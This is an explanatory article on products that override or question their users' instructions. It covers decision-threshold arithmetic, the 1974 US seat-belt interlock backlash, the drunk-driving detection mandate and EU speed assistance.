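# Consumer and legal expectations of products that second-guess their users

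## How products second-guess their users

A product second-guesses its user when it acts on its own judgement of what the user wants or should do, rather than simply on the user's input. A phone keyboard does this when it replaces a word, as does hospital software that blocks a prescription or a bank that holds a payment its customer has just ordered. The maker builds this judgement in beforehand as a rule or a statistical model, so a user who disputes it is in dispute with a company. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as buying, sending or deleting, also second-guess their users. People instruct them in ordinary language, which nearly always leaves something to interpret.

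### Slips and choices

A product may intervene to correct input the user did not intend, or to challenge a deliberate choice that it treats as unwise or dangerous to someone else.

The psychologist Donald Norman studied roughly 1,000 slips, which *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defined as actions the person did not intend. The definition excluded errors in setting goals and making decisions. A driver slips, for example, by meaning to stop at the fish shop but following the familiar road home without stopping. Users of one experimental text editor slipped by typing the word "edit" while the program was in command mode. The program read the letters as commands, destroyed the whole manuscript and then disabled the undo function. Because the program did exactly what its input specified, the example is an argument for some second-guessing.

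A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, in the classification Reason uses in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A physician who applies the wrong formula to a kidney patient's antibiotic has made what Reason calls a mistake, because the physician wrote the intended dose but the plan itself was bad. The difference affects how a product's maker can resolve the error. Showing the first physician the figure is enough, because the correction serves what the physician wanted all along. The second physician may see the intended dose on the screen and confirm it.

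Contesting a choice therefore needs a justification that correcting a slip does not. Philosophers have long debated this under the name of paternalism, which means interfering with people against their will on the ground that they will be better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* distinguishes a weak version, which allows interference only when people's chosen means will defeat their own ends, from a strong version, which also allows interference with the ends themselves. Weak paternalism permits restraining a man who is about to jump from a window because he believes he will float. If he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only strong paternalism permits it. A bank that blocks a transfer to a thief is weakly paternalistic, since hardly anyone wants to fund a thief. A car that pressures its driver to wear a seat belt is harder to classify,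 because the driver may know the risk and prefer the comfort. A device that stops a drunk person from driving is not only paternalistic, since it also protects other people.

Second-guessing users is difficult in practice because the product has only their input to go on. An instruction to pay £5,000 to a new account looks the same whether the customer has mistyped the account number, is settling a builder's invoice, or has been talked into paying a fraudster.

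### From a warning to a refusal

Interventions run from mild to strong according to how much of the original instruction survives.

| Form | Example | What becomes of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | A car chimes because the driver's belt is unfastened. | It goes ahead at once. |
| Ask for confirmation | A computer asks whether the user really wants to delete 400 files. | It waits for a yes. |
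| Delay | A phone imposes a one-day wait before it will accept apps from unverified developers. | It goes ahead later, if the user still wants it. |
| Alter the input | A keyboard changes "teh" to "the". | A different instruction takes its place, unless the user notices. |
| Refuse | A 1974-model American car would not start until those in front had buckled up. | Nothing happens until the user meets the condition. |

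Alteration carries a danger that the milder forms lack, because the user may never learn that anything happened. The order does not rank the forms by how annoying they are, since most people would rather have a keyboard fix a word than wait a day for an app.

A delay suits cases where someone else is influencing the user. Google's one-day wait for unverified software is an example. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) presented it as a route for experienced users who want to take "educated risks" with such software. The user must also restart the phone, which ends any call or remote session a scammer might be using to give directions. Google began rolling out the procedure in August 2026. TechRepublic's *Google Tightens Android Sideloading* (2026) pointed out that people who know exactly what they are installing face the same barrier.

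Any of these forms of intervention may allow an override, meaning that the user can make the product carry out the original instruction anyway. A soft stop is an intervention the user can override, and a hard stop is one the user cannot. Hospitals commonly use these terms, but less strictly. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a soft stop lets a physician go on with a scan after typing in a reason, while a passive alert needs only an acknowledgement. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* counts an acknowledgement as enough for a soft stop, and says a hard stop may be overridden after a call to a pharmacist or specialist. Overrides therefore vary in how much effort they take, and that effort matters as much as whether an override is possible.

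*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals of a "nearly hard-stop" alert against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. The alert blocked the order, and a clinician could override it only by telephoning the pharmacy or entering one specified medical reason. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to this alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned to warn them. Clinicians left the order alone for at least ten minutes after 57% of the 194 blocks, compared with 13.5% of the 148 comparable orders in the other group. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined.

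The hospital's ethics board at first doubted whether it was right to withhold the alert from anyone. It later halted the trial early because four patients whose clinicians had the alert received treatment late or not at all. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The trial also did not establish how many bleeds the alert had prevented, so nobody could say whether it did more good than harm.

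The philosophical idea of soft paternalism supports letting users override a product's objections. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge, with no time or common language in which to warn him. Soft paternalism permits holding him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does and still wants to cross, he may. A confirmation box or a short delay follows the same pattern, provided that the product then accepts the user's answer.

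### False alarms, misses and base rates

A product raises a false alarm when it intervenes against a sound instruction, and misses when it fails to intervene against a bad one. With a given detector, a maker can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Stricter criteria for raising a flag cause fewer false alarms but, as *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) notes, miss more of the true targets.

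The proportion of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all instructions that are mistaken or harmful. Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that a detector flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the genuine ones. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 999 of the 99,900 genuine ones. By Bayes' rule, a flagged payment then has a 90 in 1,089 chance, about 8%, of being fraudulent. Most alarms are false, even though the detector misclassifies only about 1% of payments, because genuine payments are so much more common than fraudulent ones.

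It is tempting to conclude that such a detector is useless. Whether it is depends on what the two kinds of error cost.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an instruction is wrong, L the loss avoided by stopping it, and C the cost of stopping a sound one. A stop saves L with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p. On average it pays when

pL > (1 − p)C.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(C + L) > C, and so

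p > C / (C + L).

In an invented example, a fraudulent payment would lose £5,000, and needlessly holding a genuine one costs £50 in telephone calls and lateness. A bank breaks even by holding payments whose probability of fraud is 50/5,050, just under 1%. Among 101 such payments, stopping the one fraud saves £5,000 and the 100 needless holds cost £5,000. About 99 in every 100 customers whose payments are held at this threshold therefore experience the hold as an error.

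With the detector described above, a flagged payment has an 8% chance of being fraudulent, well above this threshold. If fraud were ten times rarer, at one payment in 10,000, and nothing else changed, that chance would drop to 0.9%, and holding the payment would no longer be worthwhile.

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the rule in medicine to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer on how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) applied the rule to card payments and concluded that it can be rational to refuse a large transaction that is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, catching a fraud brings a benefit of $20, approving a fraud loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate payment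 earns 2% of it. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $50 purchase if the probability of fraud is above about 23%, and a $1,000 purchase if it is above just under 4%. The threshold never falls below about 2%, however large the payment, because the earnings the bank gives up by refusing a legitimate payment also grow with its size.

Besides acting or doing nothing, a program can ask the user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out when to do each for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. The program does nothing if the probability is below a lower threshold, opens the calendar if it is above an upper one, and asks the user if it is in between. The thresholds also vary with circumstances. An unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is deep in other work,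 so the threshold for acting should be higher then.

The width of the middle band depends on how far the user's answer can be trusted, which differs between slips and choices. Suppose, in the payment example, that a question costs £1 and a hold catches every bad payment. If 90% of users with a bad payment recognise the problem when asked, which is plausible for a mistyped account number, asking is the best option for any p between about 0.02% and 9%. If only 20% do, because a fraudster has coached the rest, the band narrows to between 0.1% and 1.2%. Above 1.2%, the bank does better to hold the payment, whatever the customer says.

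Asking questions also has drawbacks. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a robot that must diagnose its own failures. If the penalty for asking is 3 units, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty is 10 units, it should never ask. Questions can also delay other agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one human supervisor, and a question that one agent could have answered from old records may hold up another agent's question that only the supervisor can answer. However, people do not necessarily resent interruptions. Weitekamp (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 participants supervise error-prone agents, and 81% preferred checks along the way to a single check at the end. Tasks with these intermediate checks also took about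 14% less time.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula treats each instruction separately, so it leaves out some of the harm of a false alarm, which also makes users more likely to ignore the next alarm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, many of which they did not consider clinically relevant. If users dismiss nine in ten stops without reading them, a soft stop avoids only a tenth of L, and with C unchanged, the threshold in the payment example rises from 1% to 9%.

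Autonomy is harder to quantify. Consequentialists who value it can roughly account for it by adding a sum to C for the indignity of having a machine overrule a sound decision. A Kantian would object that adults have a right to make their own decisions, including bad ones, and that no amount of avoided loss justifies overriding that right. Consent given in advance partly answers this objection. People who know that they tend to discount future benefits might agree beforehand to a rule that makes them buckle up, and a user who switches on a spending limit has done much the same thing.

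A user's insistence on going ahead counts for much less when L includes harm to third parties, as it does with a drunk driver. In the Philadelphia trial, the clinicians were the users, but patients suffered both the bleeding and the late treatment.

L and C may also fall on different people, and whoever sets the threshold will tend to count only their own share. Suppose a bank must refund fraud victims in full, and £45 of the £50 cost of a needless hold falls on the customer. The bank's private threshold is then 5/5,005, or 0.1%, so it will hold payments that are 99.9% likely to be genuine. Without the duty to refund, the bank has no direct financial reason to hold anything. Similarly, according to *AWARE* (2025), issuers of weather alerts have historically covered wider areas than necessary, partly to manage liability, and people outside the danger zone receive needless alerts as a result.

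The law can change who bears these losses, and it does so in response to two complaints. "You should have stopped me" follows a miss, when a car, bank or piece of software let a harmful instruction through and the user, or someone the user injured, argues that a better design would have caught it. "You had no right to stop me" follows a false alarm, or sometimes a correct alarm about a risk the user understood and wanted to take. A maker that lowers its threshold for intervening will get fewer complaints of the first kind but more of the second, and only a better detector reduces both.

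## Seat-belt interlocks and the backlash of 1974

Most 1974-model cars sold in the United States had a seat-belt interlock, which kept the car from starting until everyone in the front seats had buckled up. The federal government began requiring interlocks in August 1973, and Congress abolished the requirement in October 1974. Thirty years later, carmakers and regulators were still wary of belt devices that the public might find too intrusive, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review that Congress had requested.

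### How the device worked

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, preferred passive restraints, mainly airbags, because they protect people without their having to do anything. When these were delayed, it turned to stopgaps. From January 1972, cars without passive restraints had to have a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if the driver put the car in gear unbelted. Drivers learned to silence the buzzer permanently by buckling the belt once and tucking it behind the seat, or by knotting it so it could not retract. NHTSA introduced the interlock to stop these workarounds.

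The sequence began when a sensor in a front seat detected an occupant. That person then had to buckle the belt, or at least pull it more than four inches out of its retractor. A logic circuit tracked the order of events, so a belt fastened before anyone sat down did not count. The driver and any front passenger had to repeat the sequence at every start. Otherwise, a light and buzzer came on and the key would not work the starter motor. Unbuckling on the road set off the buzzer but did not stop the car.

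The interlock sometimes kept a car from starting even when the driver had buckled up. Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, interviewed 2,226 owners and drivers of 1974 models by telephone for NHTSA. About one in five (19%) reported a malfunction, most often a car that would not start with the belt fastened, and about half of those drivers still had the fault. Cargo also caused false alarms, because a bag of groceries on the front seat could register as an unbelted passenger. NHTSA noted decades later, in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2013), that weight sensors have trouble distinguishing occupants from cargo.

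Thirty-three percent of drivers told Westefeld and Phillips that someone had disabled the interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% left it connected but got around it by buckling the belt behind their backs, hooking the belt to the door handle, or starting the engine without sitting on the seat. Together, these groups made up nearly half of the drivers, although NHTSA had designed the interlock as a hard stop.

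### The effect on belt use

Researchers compared the interlock with the earlier buzzer in rental cars and on the road. Cohen and Brown recorded belt use in rental fleets for NHTSA before the rule took effect. Robertson observed drivers at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas. The Transportation Research Board reports both studies. For *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (1976), Westefeld and Phillips had observers watch traffic in 19 cities and checked each car's model year against its registration.

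| Belt use observed | No device | Buzzer and light | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental cars, share of trips | 23% | 49–51% | 56% |
| 138 roadside sites | 23% (1972 models) | 28% (1973 models) | 59% (1974 models) |
| 19 cities | not compared | about 28% (1973 models) | about 67% (1974 models) |

Belt use was higher with the interlock than with the buzzer by a wide margin in privately owned cars, but in rental cars the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Renters have little reason to tamper with a car they will soon return, so the buzzer worked on them, whereas many private owners had silenced theirs. This suggests that the interlock did better in private cars mainly because it was harder to defeat.

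The road figures also reflect a new belt in the 1974 models, which combined the lap and shoulder belts in one piece. In the last two months of 1974, 41% of front-seat occupants in 1974 models wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 5% in 1973 models. Some of that difference must come from the new belt, because many people in the older cars wore the lap belt alone. Including people who wore only the lap belt narrows the gap to 51% against 28%.

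The gains faded as owners learned to defeat the interlock and the equipment aged. Use of both belts in 1974 models fell from 64% in February 1974 to 41% in November, and Westefeld and Phillips found it down to 35% by June 1975. Some of the gain remained in a later NHTSA survey, reported by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, in which 29.2% of drivers of 1974 models wore belts, compared with 21.1% of drivers of 1976 models, which had never had the interlock.

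### What Congress banned

Drivers who resented the interlock wrote to their members of Congress. The Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments, enacted on October 27, 1974, barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way of meeting a safety standard. The ban also covered any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. It applied only to NHTSA, which pointed out in the Federal Register that carmakers remained free to fit interlocks.

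NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and buzzer lasting four to eight seconds. Westefeld and Phillips tested this reminder in another study by modifying 818 rental cars and observing drivers leaving the Phoenix airport. Of the drivers with the new reminder, 13.1% wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical justification for the eight-second limit. NHTSA then went back to promoting passive restraints. The Supreme Court later considered this history in *Geier v. American Honda*, a case about a car without an airbag.

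Congress loosened the ban in 2012. Under section 30124 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a safety standard may not require a manufacturer to use an interlock that prevents "starting or operating" a vehicle with an unbelted occupant, but NHTSA may accept an interlock as one way of complying. The limit on buzzers is gone. The 2012 law also repealed an exemption that had let businesses disable belt interlocks and buzzers despite the general rule against disabling safety equipment.

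### Why drivers rejected it

The usual explanation for the backlash is that people hate being forced, and there is good evidence for it. In the telephone survey, 59% of drivers had an unfavourable impression of the interlock and 36% a favourable one. Among those who usually wore no belt, 87% had an unfavourable impression. In a 1978 national survey by Hart Research, respondents preferred automatic crash protection, by two to one, to policies that force people to buckle up through an interlock or a fine. Psychologists call this urge to win back a threatened freedom "reactance".

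But 41% of the drivers who usually wore both belts also disliked the interlock, although it only required them to do what they already did. Some may have objected on principle. Others had practical reasons, since only 31% of all the drivers called their shoulder belt comfortable and 43% had received no instructions for using it. Dislike of compulsion also does not easily explain the ban on long buzzers, which irritate drivers but do not stop them from driving.

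The interlock obstructed most drivers because few wore seat belts. The National Academies put belt use at the time at only 12 to 15%, so the interlock required more than eight in ten drivers to change their habits. In 2022, NHTSA observed 91.6% belt use in front seats, a rate at which an interlock would obstruct fewer than one in ten.

The introduction was also hurried. NHTSA gave carmakers only six months' notice, according to The Detroit Bureau, a motoring news site. The Transportation Research Board could find only one study that the agency had funded beforehand, the one in rental cars. A third of the renters said they would disconnect such a system in their own car, about the same proportion as the owners who later reported a disabled interlock. NHTSA went ahead despite this warning, so a lack of data cannot be the whole explanation. But a longer trial in private cars would have exposed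 the malfunctions and the fading effect before the device reached millions of drivers.

The later success of seat-belt laws is the best evidence that Americans had no fixed objection to compulsion. New York passed the first such law in 1984, and 42 states had one by 1992. Over those eight years, observed belt use rose from 14% to 62%, according to the Transportation Research Board. But a fine is less coercive than an engine that won't start, because the driver can still leave unbelted and take the risk.

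The people whose behavior interlocks are meant to change may not have become much more receptive either. A telephone survey published in 2013 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that only about half of full-time belt users supported interlocks, and support was lower among everyone else. So compulsion was probably a real cause of the 1974 backlash, but it became politically fatal because it affected most drivers at once, every time they started their cars, through unreliable equipment.

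### The return of milder versions

Ford voluntarily revived the long reminder in some of its 2000 models. Its BeltMinder began chiming about a minute after the legally required warning if the driver was still unbelted and the car was moving. It chimed for six seconds, paused for thirty, and repeated the cycle for up to five minutes. An early study in Oklahoma found belt use 7% higher among drivers of Fords with the system than among drivers of recent Fords without it.

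NHTSA and the Canadian transport ministry then tested a gearshift delay on 101 commercial drivers. Unbelted drivers could either buckle up or wait about eight seconds to shift into gear. Belt use rose by 37 to 40% from its starting level, according to NHTSA's *Technical Approaches To Increase Seat Belt Use* (2020), and drivers who had buckled up tended to stay buckled for the whole trip.

In October 2012, as soon as the law allowed it, BMW asked NHTSA to accept an interlock in place of the crash test with unbelted dummies. It argued that designing only for belted occupants would allow lighter and roomier cars. NHTSA refused, partly because BMW had not explained how it would stop owners from disabling the device. Anyone who did so would be riding unbelted in a car designed for people wearing belts. In later simulations, restraints designed without the unbelted test lowered the injury risk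 for belted occupants but raised it for unbelted ones.

General Motors offered a seat-belt interlock as an option on 2015 vehicles for company fleets. The car starts normally but will not shift out of park while the driver or front passenger is unbelted. This suits drivers' habits better than the 1974 ignition interlock, since about 70% of motorists buckle up only after starting the engine, according to General Motors survey data cited by the National Academies. An ignition interlock therefore stops many people who were about to buckle up anyway.

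IIHS tested the gearshift interlock on 32 Maryland drivers who had recently received a ticket for not wearing a belt. According to Automotive Fleet, the researchers did not tell them the study was about belts. All of them drove for a week with an ordinary reminder. In the second week half of them had the interlock, and they spent 16% more of their travel time belted than before. Six of these 16 found a way around it.

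Sixteen people who always wore belts also drove the car. After driving with a gearshift interlock, about 80% of all the participants found it acceptable, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. More than 80% favoured stronger reminders, but only 32% favoured an ignition interlock, the stricter design used in 1974.

In an NHTSA-funded trial, 48 part-time belt users drove for one week without an interlock and two weeks with one. Half had a gearshift interlock, and half had a limiter that held the car below 15 miles per hour until those in front buckled up. Unbelted driving time fell by about 14% on average. Eight drivers, all of whom seldom wore belts, cheated by sitting on a fastened belt or waiting out the gearshift interlock's 30-second timer.

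A persistent reminder may work as well as an interlock. IIHS tested stronger reminders or a speed limiter on another 49 recently ticketed drivers and combined the results with those of its earlier trial. Belt use was 30 to 34% higher with persistent reminders than with an intermittent one, 33% higher with the speed limiter and 16% higher with the gearshift interlock. IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* estimated that persistent reminders in every vehicle could save nearly 1,500 lives a year. However, these trials lasted only a week or two per driver, whereas the effect of the 1974 interlock took months to fade.

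Drivers may also like reminders better, but this is less certain. According to NHTSA's summary of an IIHS test on a closed course, drivers found reminders more acceptable than interlocks. The published version, *Consumer acceptance of enhanced seat belt reminders, a gearshift interlock* (Kidd and Singer, 2019), reported no difference in acceptability, although the 28 volunteers expected interlocks to be more effective.

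Regulators have chosen reminders. The current minimum audible warning is still only four seconds and applies only to the driver's belt. Most new cars have front-seat warnings of at least 90 seconds, which NHTSA took as a sign that consumers accept them. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) required an audible warning for both the driver and the front passenger that continues while the car is moving at 10 km/h or more with the belt unfastened. For the rear seats, it required a visual warning to the driver at the start of a trip, and both a visual and an audible warning if someone unbuckles on the way. NHTSA expects the rule to save about 50 lives a year.

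Carmakers originally had to comply by September 2026 for the front seats and September 2027 for the rear. They objected that they could not redesign instrument panels and test new software across all their models in time. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) moved both dates to September 1, 2028. From then, new cars will have to sound the kind of continuous warning that Congress outlawed in 1974, but the law still forbids NHTSA from requiring an interlock.

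## Alcohol detectors, speed limiters and automatic brakes

Congress had banned mandatory seat-belt interlocks, but in 2021 it ordered NHTSA to require a device that stops people from driving drunk. NHTSA has not yet written the rule, largely because no detector is accurate enough. Speed warnings and automatic brakes, which interfere with the driver more mildly or more briefly, are much more common.

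### What section 24220 requires

The order is in section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. Supporters call it the HALT Drunk Driving Act, after the Abbas family, five of whom died in 2019 when a drunk driver hit their car. The section gave NHTSA until November 2024 to write a standard for all new passenger vehicles, and up to three more years if no standard could meet the usual legal requirements by then.

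NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, quotes the definition. A car can comply by monitoring the driver's performance to identify impairment, by detecting a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, or by doing both. It must do this "passively" and accurately, and "prevent or limit" its own operation when it detects either. NHTSA takes "passively" to mean without any direct action by the people in the car, which rules out a tube that the driver has to blow into. Since limiting the car's operation is enough, a car that could still crawl might comply. The definition does not mention an override.

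### How the detectors work

NHTSA and the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, a non-profit, have been developing two alcohol sensors since 2008. The breath sensor measures alcohol and carbon dioxide in a sample of cabin air. The carbon dioxide level indicates how much the surrounding air has diluted the driver's breath. The sensor has to distinguish the driver's breath from the passengers', or it would prevent a sober driver from taking drunk friends home. Several states have put a version in government vehicles, but the driver still has to breathe towards it, so it is not yet passive. The touch sensor shines infrared light into a fingertip and estimates the alcohol in the tissue from the light that comes back.

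Cameras detect impairment less directly, by inferring it from the driver's face and eye movements, often combined with data from the car, such as how much it weaves in its lane. Most systems on sale look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the notice that began work on the rule, listed telling such states apart as an unsolved problem. An alert may bring a tired or distracted driver's attention back to the road, but it will not make a drunk driver sober. A system that cannot tell a tired driver from a drunk one therefore has no good basis for choosing whether to sound an alert or prevent the person from driving.

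The safe response also depends on when the car detects impairment. A car that measures alcohol before it moves can keep the driver from shifting into gear. It can detect weaving only once it is on the road, where stopping in its lane could cause the crash the device is meant to prevent.

### Why NHTSA considers them too inaccurate

In February 2026 NHTSA told Congress that no car in production could passively measure an alcohol level of 0.08 grams per deciliter, the legal limit in nearly every state. Two reviews it published in 2024 had found no commercial product that detected alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. NHTSA considers the error rate around the legal limit unacceptably high. It also needs a test whose result a carmaker can predict with certainty. It has built a prototype for such a test that imitates a drunk person's breath, but no production car has an alcohol sensor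 to try it on.

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for the law, disagrees, and its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) says that passive technology already exists. Stephanie Manning of MADD made the same argument in the Associated Press's *Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?*, adding that companies had not deployed the technology as MADD would like. Prototypes do exist, but NHTSA objects that nobody has independently verified one accurate enough for every car in the country.

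Detectors need such high accuracy because drunk trips are rare. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 is impaired. If every car had a detector that was right 99.9% of the time for both drunk and sober drivers, it would stop nearly all of the 127 million impaired trips, but also 0.1% of the 226.9 billion sober ones, or about 227 million. In nearly two-thirds of stops, the driver would be sober. A person who makes 1,000 trips a year and never drinks could expect one wrongful stop a year.

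| Accuracy for drunk and sober drivers | Sober trips stopped | Impaired trips stopped | Share of stops that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.27 billion | 126 million | 95% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127 million | 64% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 127 million | 15% |

NHTSA's estimate for 99.9% accuracy is lower, at "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, even though it includes drunk drivers whom the device misses. The agency does not show its calculation. It may have meant the early years, when only new cars would have the device. Americans buy roughly 16 million new vehicles a year and have nearly 300 million on the road, so the first year's models would produce about 5% of the errors, or 11 to 12 million. A warning from the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, is consistent with this explanation. According to the Associated Press, the association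 told regulators that one false positive in 10,000 trips could stop thousands of sober drivers a day. That rate would stop about 62,000 a day across all 227 billion trips, but about 3,000 if only the first year's models had the device.

Another possibility is that NHTSA expects errors mainly near the legal limit. A sensor that measures alcohol is unlikely to read 0.08 in someone who has drunk nothing, so its false stops would fall mostly on people who have had a drink or two. If such people make 1% to 10% of all trips, an error rate of 0.1% on those trips gives 2 million to 23 million false stops. This explanation would not work for a camera, because a tired driver can look drunk.

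A detector may be worth having even if most of the drivers it stops are sober, as with the bank that holds suspicious payments. NHTSA puts the cost to society of deaths in alcohol-related crashes at about $165 billion in 2023, or roughly $1,300 per impaired trip. If 99.9% accurate detectors prevented nearly all those trips, the benefit would be about $730 for every false stop. Most sober drivers would lose less than that by waiting for a taxi. At 99% accuracy, the benefit falls to about $70 per false stop, and stopping drivers becomes hard to justify.

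These rough sums leave out injuries and damage, which would strengthen the case for the device, but they also assume that nobody disables it or borrows an older car. An average also obscures serious individual harms, such as a parent being unable to get a sick child to hospital. NHTSA knows of no technology that anyone claims is close to 99.9% accurate.

### The "kill switch" dispute

Opponents call the device a "kill switch", which suggests that someone could turn the car off remotely. Social media posts claimed that the government would be able to turn off 2027 models. Hughes (2026) explained in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* that this claim is false. Section 24220 requires the car itself to prevent or limit driving and gives nobody else a way to do so.

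MADD (2026) also listed GPS tracking, government surveillance, and the collection or sale of driver data as things the law does not authorize. This is weaker reassurance about data than it seems, because a practice can be legal without being authorized by this law. NHTSA counts privacy and cybersecurity among the issues it must resolve before proposing a rule.

Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, has also objected to leaving the decision to the car. He gave the example of a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbor's pet, after which the car classifies her as impaired and disables itself. In a House debate reported by ArcaMax, Massie asked how a driver could appeal the decision. The law provides no appeal. However, his example assumes that the car infers impairment from steering, and an accurate alcohol sensor would not be affected by the swerve.

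On January 22, 2026, the House voted 268 to 164 against Massie's amendment to block funds for carrying out section 24220 (roll call 43; Bill Sponsor, 2026). Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House* reported that 160 Republicans voted for the amendment and 57 against. An earlier Massie amendment lost more narrowly in November 2023, by 201 to 229 (Bill Sponsor, 2023).

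Opponents did better in committee, where House Appropriations voted 33 to 26 in June 2026 for an amendment by two Republicans and a Democrat that would deny funding for the rule (Moran, *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*, 2026). The amendment would let the Secretary of Transportation study the technology instead. The committee then approved the transportation spending bill by 34 to 27 (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’*, 2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 9170 (119th)* (2026) lists that bill as awaiting action by the full House. A separate bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, would repeal the mandate. Its sponsor, Representative Scott Perry, was still promoting it in July, citing privacy and cost (McGreevy, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*, 2026).

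The mandate remains law, but NHTSA had issued no rule by late October 2026 and has given no date for one, according to Fix (2026), in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*. Even supporters expect no decision before 2027, and carmakers would then have another two or three years to comply. They may adopt the technology voluntarily before then. IIHS plans to add features that address risky behavior, such as impaired driving, to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, and a bill in Congress would pay $45 million to whoever deploys the first consumer-ready device.

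### Breath interlocks for convicted drivers

Many states already require people convicted of drunk driving to use an interlock that is far more intrusive than anything section 24220 proposes. *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts* (Walford, 2026) explains that the driver has to blow into a tube to start the car, which stays off if the device detects more than a set amount of alcohol. The device also requires further breaths at random intervals during the trip, so that the driver can't get around the test by having a sober friend provide the first one.

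NHTSA says ignition interlocks are proven to be effective for convicted drivers. MADD credits them with blocking more than 336,000 starts in 2025 by drivers at or above the 0.08 limit, and with cutting repeat offenses by 67%. But blocked starts are a poor measure of lives saved, because NHTSA's figures work out to only about one alcohol-related death for every 10,000 impaired trips. If each blocked start would otherwise have led to an impaired trip of average risk, the devices prevented about 30 deaths. The true figure could be lower, because one person may try several times in an evening, or higher, because convicted drivers may be more dangerous than average.

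Public acceptance of these interlocks makes sense given how often convicted drivers try to drive drunk. Suppose that one in 100 of their starts is impaired (an invented figure) and that the device is again 99.9% accurate. Out of 100,000 starts, it would block 999 drunk ones and 99 sober ones, so about 91% of its stops would be right. If every driver had the same detector, most of its stops would be wrong.

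Convicted drivers have already endangered other people, which also gives the state a moral reason to check them at every start that it doesn't have for other drivers. The alternative for them is often a suspended license, and an interlock is less restrictive because it lets them keep driving to work.

Even so, support for offender interlocks has limits. MADD gave 24 states and Puerto Rico a failing grade for their interlock laws in 2026. Some states let offenders avoid the device by waiting out a license suspension, and others exempt first-time offenders. *Lawmakers gut major DUI reform through 'hostile amendments'* (Hepler and Lewis, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a California Senate committee removed an interlock requirement for first-time offenders from a drunk-driving bill that had widespread support in the state capital.

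### Speed limiters

Under a 2019 regulation, every new car sold in the European Union since July 2024 has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which the driver can override. The car finds the speed limit by reading road signs with a camera, looking up its position on a digital map, or both. If the driver exceeds the limit, the car sounds a warning, vibrates, pushes back against the driver's foot through the accelerator, or gently reduces power, depending on which response the manufacturer chose.

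Despite its name, the speed limiter is required by the regulation to let drivers exceed the speed it prompts, so where a car reduces power, drivers can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. They can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. Switching it off for every trip takes little effort each time but may become irritating.

A car can show the wrong speed limit because a truck hides a sign, the camera picks up a sign meant for an exit road, or the map is out of date. The EU's technical rules require the correct limit over roughly 90% of the distance in an approval test, so a car that barely passed could show the wrong limit for about six minutes of an hour's drive at steady speed. A limit that is too low gives the driver false alarms, and one that is too high makes the car miss real speeding.

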